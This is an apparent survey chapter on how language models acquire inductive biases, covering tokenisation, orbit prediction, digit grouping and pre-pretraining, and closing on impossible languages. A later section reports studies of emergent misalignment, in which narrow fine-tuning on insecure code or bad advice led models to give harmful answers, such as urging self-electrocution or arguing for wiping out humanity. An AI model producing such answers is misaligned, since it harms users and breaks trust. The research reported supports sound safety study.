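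Repetition can also make a model store examples word for word. Biderman and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which verbatim memorisation required substantial repetition. Many texts that seemed to have been memorised after a single exposure had instead been reconstructed from templates or common patterns. Models absorbed text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, although they had more unused capacity before that. A model may need some command of the language before it can store a passage exactly, so the same number of repetitions can have different effects at different stages of training.

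## Tokenisation and input format

Splitting the same text into different tokens can change what a network learns from it. Developers usually fix the tokenisation before training starts. It determines which inputs the network initially represents as similar and how much of a problem it must solve in a single prediction.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close relative. BPE starts with single characters (in practice bytes, the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. On the string "banana band", it works as follows:

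1. The pair "a" and "n" occurs three times, more than any other, so "an" becomes a token. The string is now b·an·an·a·(space)·b·an·d.
2. The pair "b" and "an" occurs twice and every other pair once, so "ban" becomes a token. The string is now ban·an·a·(space)·ban·d.

A real tokeniser keeps merging until its vocabulary reaches a preset size, often tens of thousands of tokens. It then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so "bandana" becomes ban·d·an·a.

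Tokenisers often merge a space with the word that follows, but they leave some spaces as separate tokens. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a small language model developed a distinct internal structure for spacing tokens. They attribute the structure's importance partly to the tokeniser, which left many spaces unmerged.

The network receives each token as an identification number and looks up the token's embedding, which is a list of weights. Embeddings usually start random. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random embeddings is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, whether the tokens are "play" and "plays" or "play" and "seven". Shuffling the identification numbers before training would make no difference on average. Any similarity between "play" and "plays", or between 7 and 8, must therefore come from the training data.

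### Orbits as sequences of tokens

Words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings, so a language model may lose little by starting without information about which words are similar. Similarity matters more for positions in space, because a planet behaves almost identically at two neighbouring points. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits acquires Newton's law of gravitation.

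They simulated solar systems, leaving out the pull between planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They cut this range into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide and gave each bin its own token. After training on 20 billion tokens, a transformer with 109 million weights predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain.)

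Such accuracy does not show which regularity the network acquired, because every simulated orbit fits both Kepler's description and Newton's. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton explained it by a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To tell such possibilities apart, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which treats a pretrained network as a learner and examines how it generalises from a little new data:

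1. Choose a state, meaning the quantities that matter according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics these are masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on inputs outside the small datasets.

When the labels are 0 or 1 and the number of states is finite, the probe gives two scores:

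R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so both scores are necessary.

Orbital states vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a learner given the true state as input. They used 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

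They also fine-tuned the network to output the force. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems, they ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. For the oracle, the same search found the correct law every time, so the method works when the predictions follow the law. The network probably does not use these formulas, since a formula search returns something for any set of numbers, but they do show that its predictions did not follow Newton's law.

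Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello, where each token is a move. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, the result often had some squares wrong but the correct set of legal moves. Predicting the next move requires only the legal moves, and the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

The architecture also mattered. On a task that tracked a marker moving among five places, every architecture always predicted a legal move, but the transformer's R-IB was 0.48, compared with 0.57 to 0.78 for four architectures that keep a running state.

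### The cost of 7,000 bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the bins. Because neighbouring bins start with unrelated embeddings, the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They measured how well it had learned this with a linear probe. If Eᵢ is the embedding of bin i and xᵢ is the bin's true position, the probe finds the direction t that brings the products Eᵢ·t as close as possible to the positions xᵢ.

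The probe reached an R² of only 0.86 on each coordinate for the network that Vafa and colleagues released. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Calculating a force requires the distance r, and the network could not get r accurately from positions this inaccurate, though it could have stored better ones in a nonlinear form that the probe would miss.

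Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on a simpler problem, predicting points along sine waves, and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Using eight times as many bins multiplies 1 − R² by 8^1.33, or about 16. To cancel that increase, the data must grow by a factor of 16^(1/1.15), or about 11. Eight times the data would keep the number of examples per bin constant, but 1 − R² would still be about 45 per cent higher than before.

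The formula comes from runs with 64 to 1,024 bins and at most about 100,000 tokens, and it does not extend to the orbit model. For that model's 7,000 bins and 100 million tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about 0.00004, which would be an almost perfect map. But when Liu and colleagues trained networks of that size on sine waves, improvement slowed markedly as the data grew. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal, while larger embeddings made little difference.

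A developer can also enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that accumulate when a network extends an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Bins limit this drift because each prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

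Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to its own mistakes. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could be more accurate when the dataset was large.

### Ellipses or forces

Better positions did not lead the network to Newton's description. That took a second change of format, a shorter context, meaning fewer past positions for each prediction. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time step Δt

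r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position vector and a(t) is its acceleration, the force per unit of mass. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed sun. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
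|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The context length therefore changed which description the network represented precisely. The ellipse could still be calculated from the short context, because two successive positions nearly determine the whole orbit when all the suns have the same mass, as they did in the simulations. But with a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the points without calculating a force.

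The networks with long contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation of forces. A developer who chose the model with the lowest error would therefore choose the one that represents ellipses, although Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

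Linear probes support only part of this interpretation. They show that a quantity is easy to read from a network's internal signals, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. An R² of 0.9 also means that each network carried a good deal of information about the description it supposedly lacked. The researcher must know in advance which quantity to look for, and the figures for force come from whichever layer gave the best fit. A probe can even succeed on random embeddings if they have more dimensions than there are items to fit.

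The inductive bias probe avoids some of these problems because it tests how a network generalises. Fine-tuning the two-position network to predict forces on new orbits would show whether its representation of force also gives it a bias towards Newton's law.

### Words on either side of the cut-off

In ordinary text, tokenisation affects the probability a model assigns to a word. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model predicts it in one step. Otherwise it might have to predict "he" and then "llo". A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way, since the characters are the same.

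Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because BPE selects frequent words. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, avoided this problem by using the order in which BPE adds tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 includes the 31,999th token but not the 32,001st, although BPE would have added them almost one after the other. They continued the merging beyond the limit to find the tokens that narrowly missed it. They then fitted a line to the models' average log-probabilities for 5,000 candidates around the cut-off, allowing for a jump at the cut-off.

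In a model with 57 million non-embedding weights, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88, in natural logarithms, means that having its own token made a string between 17 and 18 times as probable. In models with 340 million and 850 million weights, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. It was no smaller in the 850-million-weight model than in the 340-million-weight one, and it did not seem to decline during training in either. In the smallest model, the difference fell sharply by step 2,000 and then slowly grew, even as the model's predictions improved.

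Candidates on either side of the cut-off are about equally common, so frequency cannot explain the jump. The effect is specific to tokens near the cut-off, in fairly small models trained on English. We also cannot tell from these probabilities whether the models learned different rules of grammar or meaning.

### Patterns inside tokens

Artificial data make it easier to see how tokens can help a network find a pattern. In a Markov source of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the previous k symbols. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, used a source of order 2 in which each bit differs from the bit two places earlier with probability 0.8. The best possible predictor has an average loss of 0.72 bits per symbol. A model that learns only how often zeros and ones occur has an average loss of 1 bit, because both are equally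 common.

Transformers trained on the raw bits stayed at the higher loss across many settings. With a BPE vocabulary of just ten tokens, transformers with as little as one seventieth of the weights came close to the best possible loss. They still mostly ignored the context and predicted each token at roughly its overall frequency, but this was enough because the tokens themselves contained the pattern.

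A calculation for a simpler source, in which each bit differs from the previous one with probability 0.8, shows why. If every token holds r bits and the model knows only token frequencies, the cost per bit is

(1 + 0.72(r − 1)) / r.

Only the first bit of each token takes a full bit to encode, because the token's frequency already reflects how the other bits depend on it. The average for each bit of data falls to 0.79 bits with four-bit tokens and 0.75 with ten-bit tokens. Tokenisation in effect captures part of the regularity before the network starts training.

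The original claim that transformers fail without tokenisation was too strong. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers for longer on raw symbols from randomly chosen Markov sources. A network with two layers and one attention head per layer learned sources up to order 4, and one with three layers learned order 8, the highest they tried. In *An Analysis of Tokenization*, the later conference version of the first paper, Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran say that networks without tokenisation "are incredibly slow or fail". The two sets of experiments used different kinds of Markov source, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that tokenisation has more effect on how much data and computation a transformer needs than on what it can eventually learn.

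### Groups of digits

BPE splits numbers inconsistently, so 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. Many developers therefore use a fixed rule for numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830·208·0. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) inserted commas to force grouping from the right, which gives 8·302·080. On additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the models' familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. Adding tokens without changing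 the grouping did not help.

Most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred when the answer had more digits than either number. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows the difficulty:

830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36

The leading groups, with the carry, add up to 1183, but the first token of the answer can hold only 118, so the 3 goes in the next token. GPT-3.5 got 8.25 per cent of such sums right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong.

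These tests changed the format after the models had been trained, so they show how much the models depended on grouping, but not what the models would have learned with another tokeniser. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that correctly placed commas did not harm the performance of some newer models, and sometimes improved it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did poorly on formatted numbers.

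Training from scratch gives a cleaner comparison. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that small models with one token per digit consistently outperformed those with tokens of up to three digits, at the cost of longer sequences. To find out why, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on the same sums of three-digit numbers and varied the format of the question and the answer separately. They wrote the digits in reverse order so that the network could work out each digit of the answer without the later ones. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints for each combination:

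| Format of the question | Answer in separate digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| One token per number | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the format of the answer matters most, because it determines what the network must work out in one step. When a three-digit answer is split into separate digits, the network makes three choices among ten options, each with its own loss. When the whole answer is one token, it makes a single choice among 1,000 and gets no credit for having two digits right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes a similar argument about larger models.

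The training curves support this view, since networks with separate-digit answers learned faster and more reliably. But the format of the question also mattered. At the best checkpoints, using one token for the answer instead of separate digits lowered performance by about 1 percentage point when the question was in separate digits and by about 13 when it was not.

The effect on internal representations was clearer. Just before the network began its answer, linear probes found only the first digit if the answer was written as separate digits, but all three if it was written as one token. The question's format made little difference. As with the Othello boards, the networks mostly represented what the next prediction required.

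When language models tokenise numbers differently, comparisons between them can mix differences in arithmetic ability with differences in the task each model learned. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10 per cent reported how the models tokenised numbers. Another 69 per cent compared models with different tokenisation schemes without mentioning the difference.

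### Spelling and bytes

A token's initial embedding does not indicate which letters or digits the token contains. For example, nothing in the initial embedding of "ban" indicates that it contains a "b". The network has to learn each token's spelling from text that happens to reveal it. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran mention that models with tokenisers struggle to spell out words or reverse sentences, but they did not test this.

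Numbers provide better evidence that training can recover some of the hidden structure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applied linear probes to GPT-2's embeddings of numbers below 1,000. The probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 3 or 7. In a separate experiment on adding six-digit numbers, embeddings of three-digit tokens acquired similar structure, while embeddings of six-digit tokens acquired none. With up to a million six-digit tokens, each may have been too rare to learn.

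Byte-level models read and predict single bytes, which gives them direct access to spelling and removes the vocabulary cut-off. But bytes are also a choice of units, and that choice introduces its own bias. In *Effective Context in Transformers*, Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) proved that splitting symbols into smaller units can raise the lowest loss achievable by any predictor with a limited context, even when the context covers the same stretch of data.

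Suppose a source produces the symbols a, b, c and d, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a predictor receives only the last three bits, 101. If the final two bits form a complete b, the next bit begins a new symbol. If the final 1 is the start of a symbol, the next bit completes a c or a d. The correct probabilities for the next bit may differ between the two cases, but the predictor must output the same probabilities in both. A predictor that reads whole symbols does not have this ambiguity.

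Smaller units also use up the context faster. On a binary source of order 12, a transformer reading raw bits needed a context of 12 bits to reach the best possible loss. A transformer reading tokens from a large enough vocabulary came close to that loss with a context of four tokens.

Fesharaki and colleagues suggest that these effects may explain why earlier byte- and character-level models such as ByT5 and CANINE performed worse. Their theorem covers any predictor with a limited context, so it also applies to the byte-level models of 2025 and 2026, at least on Markov sources. The penalty may be small for ordinary text, where spaces usually show where a word begins and a long context leaves little ambiguity.

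Predicting bytes also changes the task, as predicting separate digits does. The loss at each step depends only on the prediction of the next byte, so training does less to make the network compute the rest of a word in advance. Byte-level models therefore seem to replace the tokeniser's bias with a different one. Some designs combine neighbouring bytes inside the network to shorten the sequence, which reintroduces grouping in the architecture.

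## How earlier training biases later training

A network can acquire an inductive bias from data as well as from the tokeniser and architecture its developers choose. Two networks of the same design may learn different rules from the same fine-tuning examples if their pretraining differed. To detect an acquired bias, experimenters keep the later training data fixed and vary the earlier training.

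### From surface features to grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, applied this method to RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They pretrained twelve models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words.

They then fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks that required sorting sentences into two classes. Each task paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalisation, and in the training set both features predicted the label perfectly. In the task below, the grammatical feature is a main verb in the "-ing" form and the surface feature is the word "the":

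| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, label 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
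| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

All four sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so applying the grammatical rule requires finding the main verb. The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a training sentence's pattern. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers on the test sentences and the grammatical rule's answers. It is 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

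A model cannot prefer a feature that it does not represent, so Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on tasks where only one feature predicted the label. Most models scored almost perfectly, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa often followed the grammatical feature, though it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The models needed far less text to represent the grammatical features than to prefer them.

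In another experiment, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule, to measure how rare such sentences could become before the model's bias determined which rule it learned. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to adopt the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to it somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words between 0.3 and 1 per cent. Models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely.

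The preference also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without deciding examples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words is hard to interpret, because the 30-billion-word model was the public RoBERTa, which another team had pretrained partly on news and web text that the other models never saw.

### Brackets before English

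The earlier training need not be in a human language. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers briefly on formal languages and then on ordinary web text, a procedure they call pre-pretraining. They compared four languages:

- nested brackets of one type, such as ((()));
- nested brackets of 64 types, such as ([{}]);
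- crossing brackets, in which every opening bracket has a partner but pairs may overlap, such as ([{])};
- copies, in which a string is followed by itself, such as 123123.

Each model had 160 million weights and trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Training first on crossing brackets worked best. About 30 million tokens of them led to a lower final loss on web text than no preliminary training, but training on them for longer reduced the benefit. Training first on copies raised the loss regardless of duration.

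Three controls help explain the gain. Training first on random strings made the final loss worse, so a warm-up on arbitrary data is not enough. Training first on extra web text helped less than training on either language with many bracket types. It also did not improve accuracy on a test of grammar, whereas all four formal languages did. In the third control, Hu and colleagues generated strings that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in the crossing-bracket data but did not follow its rule. These strings helped less than the real ones, though matching triples helped more than matching single tokens, so the frequencies of short sequences account for only part of the benefit.

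The benefit persisted in a model with a billion weights. Training it first on crossing brackets reduced the total number of tokens it needed to reach the same loss by 33 per cent, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion.

To find out what carried over, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After also training the model on web text, they disabled the other half. The remaining heads predicted web text and judged grammar better than random sets of the same size, which suggests that the model had reused them. But the full model did better still, so heads outside this group had also become useful.

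Hu and colleagues propose that a helpful formal language has hierarchical structure and also a rule that transformers can learn reliably for strings of any length. For the second condition they use C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs transformers can provably carry out. Crossing brackets meet both conditions and copies meet neither. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because nested brackets of many types fail it and still came second, ahead of single-type brackets, which meet both. (The single-type language has only two tokens, which may have held it back.)

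These results show that preliminary training changes how efficiently a network learns from fixed text. They are weaker evidence about which rules it acquires, because the grammar test does not check which of two rules a network learned when both fit the training text. Accuracy also fell on some parts of that test.

### Distilling a prior

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023; journal version 2025) tried to train a bias they had chosen into an LSTM. They started from a Bayesian model that assigns higher prior probability to formal languages with shorter definitions. The definitions combine basic operations such as joining two strings or repeating a string. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly.

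In each round, a copy of the network trains on some strings from one language and then takes a test on other strings from it. The procedure adjusts the original network's starting weights θ so that a copy would have done better on the test. If the copy takes a single training step, the update is

θ ← θ − β ∇ L_test(θ − α ∇L_train(θ)),

where L_train and L_test are the losses on the two sets of strings, and α and β are step sizes. The result is a set of starting weights from which gradient descent should learn any language of this kind from few examples.

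McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 formal languages it had not seen. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian learner, whereas an LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes. The method worked less well for transformers.

The acquired bias mattered much less for English. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the network's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per word) was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary LSTM. The gap was wider with less data. Small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the distilled weights and 57.4 without them. The distilled network also did better on repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room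 by the kitchen", which resemble the repetition operation in the formal languages.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every hypothesis and influences learning throughout, whereas meta-learning changes only where learning starts. In the original experiments, the network made just 6 to 15 passes through each small set of examples. When Well and colleagues used about 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose as the training loss fell, most clearly for languages whose test strings rarely appeared in training.

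They also question the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. In one language, each string is n copies of A followed by n copies of B. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 examples the limit was 45, whereas a learner that had acquired the rule would have no limit.

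The same results show that meta-learning did give the starting weights an inductive bias. After only ten examples, none with n above 4, the network was correct up to n = 51, so it had learned something close to counting. Well and colleagues' evidence counts against the stronger claim that this bias matches the Bayesian model's prior, and it shows that further training can gradually weaken the bias.

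### Fine-tuning that generalises too widely

An acquired bias can also lead a model to learn more than its developer intended. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after being fine-tuned only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers advised users to electrocute themselves and others argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) mentions a survey showing that it surprised specialists.

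Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, produce the same effect. The training data are ambiguous in the same way as the sentences used to test RoBERTa. Harmful answers to medical questions fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "give bad answers to everything".

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues examined why models learn the broader rule. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

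Adding deciding examples did not solve the problem. Even with good advice on other subjects mixed in, the model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment fell to zero only when the bad advice was cut to about a twelfth, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. By comparison, 1 per cent of deciding examples was enough to change the rule that most of the RoBERTa models followed. The tests differ, though, because good advice about finance does not settle how a model should answer an open question about its wishes.

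An extra penalty did produce a narrow solution. The loss became

L = L_medical + λ · D,

where L_medical is the standard loss on the bad medical answers. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's predictions on non-medical questions differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed perfectly narrow, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. Those models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form.

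### Efficiency and stability

Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three set-ups. One added a single fixed vector to the model's internal signals, and the other two added a low-rank matrix, of rank 1 or 32, to frozen weights. They measured two properties:

- Efficiency is the ability to reach a low loss with a small change to the model. They multiplied the learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size.
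- Stability is resistance to disturbance. They replaced the learned change x with x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x, and recorded how fast the loss rose with ε. If y is as long as x, the disturbance changes only the direction of x and not its length.

The general solution was more efficient and more stable in all three set-ups. The narrow solution usually had to be larger to reach its lowest loss on the medical data, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model reverted to the general solution.

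The account resembles the explanation of grokking, in which the network learns the general rule because it fits the examples with smaller weights. But here the general solution fit the training data better, so a learner that simply minimised the loss would already choose it. The bias must come from the pretrained model, in which shifting towards harmful answers in general takes a smaller change than doing so only in medicine. Turner, Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining creates such a convenient representation of misalignment.

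A model misaligned on every subject also fits the medical data better than one misaligned only on medicine, which is puzzling. One commenter on the post suggested that the narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and that the standard loss heavily penalises the rare cases where this detection fails. Suppose a general model always gives the next token of the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits. A narrow model that gives it 0.9 in 95 per cent of cases and 0.01 in the rest has a higher average probability, but its average loss is 0.48 bits. Another commenter objected that models recognise medical questions easily, so the detection should seldom fail. The post reports no experiment that settles the point.

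### Training schedules and the original model

If a narrow solution were only slightly harder to reach, a different course of training might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that was clearly less misaligned than another while reaching the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment. These findings fit the efficiency account, but the test was weak because every schedule minimised the same loss from the same starting weights.

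The original model's internal activity on a question, measured before fine-tuning, also helped to predict where misalignment would appear. Using this activity alone, Zhang and colleagues could explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the answers became. The fine-tuning data may account for much of the rest.

Fine-tuning might instead make a model forget its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a website, because synthetic data could pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones caused less of it, so forgetting may explain some of the effect. Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models fine-tuned on good answers to the prompts used in the harmful datasets, so forgetting probably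 does not explain most of the misalignment.

### How general is the general solution?

The broader rule affects some questions more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity for each question and measured its distance from the average activity for the fine-tuning prompts. Questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is based on the best layer of each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions were also closer to the training data, so part of the correlation may come from the freedom they allow in answering.

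The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. If the models had learned a rule such as "give bad answers to everything", it should not have mattered so much whether the examples looked like code.

Li and colleagues also dispute the claim in Soligo, Turner and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Models trained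 on insecure code may therefore not learn the efficient general solution that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found for medical advice.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the length of the training answers can affect whether misalignment returns. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Misalignment appeared in the first phase, vanished after about 40 good examples and did not return. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues equalised the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the last phase. The apparent resistance to misalignment had come largely from the difference in length. Tests of stability therefore need data matched for length. The result does not refute the comparison between narrow and general solutions, because it concerns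 how easily misalignment reverses, in one model and mainly one dataset.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. The original test has only eight questions, and another language model usually grades the answers. Misalignment rates change with the choice of questions, grader and threshold. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to reduce these problems. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, and includes a check for whether a model has merely become less capable. Across eight models and 13 harmful datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways.

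Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some attribute it to a harmful persona that the model already represents, others to the intention implied by the training data, and others, including Turner, Soligo and colleagues, to properties of training. Each group has used different models, data and procedures, so we cannot yet tell from their results which explanation is right. EMERGE keeps the fine-tuning data and procedure fixed across models, but publicly released models differ in architecture, size and safety training as well as in their pretraining text. To isolate an acquired bias, researchers would need models that differ only in what they learned before fine-tuning, as the twelve smaller RoBERTa models nearly did.

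## Whether language models favour the regularities of human language

If a language model trained from scratch learns one language faster than another, the cause must be its architecture, its training procedure or the languages themselves. Researchers have therefore used such models as evidence in an older dispute about why human languages are so alike.

Noam Chomsky holds that children have an innate Universal Grammar, a set of biases specific to language that limits which languages they can acquire. Others think that biases useful for many kinds of learning could explain why human languages resemble one another. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If they are right, people must bring something to language learning that the models lack. If models learn human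 languages more easily, even though nobody built a grammar into them, general biases could explain part of the resemblance.

### Shuffling, reversing and counting

An impossible language is one that people could not acquire in the way children acquire their first language. Andrea Moro's narrower definition, which *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) quotes, covers languages in which a word's position in the sequence can rigidly determine the dependencies. Linguists do not agree on where the boundary lies, so Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, built languages that they considered uncontroversially impossible. They altered English text sentence by sentence. Their tokeniser cut "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so "They clean his very messy bookshelf." has nine tokens, including the full stop. Some of the alterations turn it into the following:

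| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle every three tokens in a fixed way | his They clean books very messy . he lf |
| Put every other token first, then the rest | They his messy he . clean very books lf |
| Reverse the sentence | . lf he books messy very his clean They |
| Put a marker four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P . |

In the last row, P shows that the verb is plural. Singular verbs lose their ending and get a different marker. (The reversed languages also contain a marker at a random position, which the table omits.)

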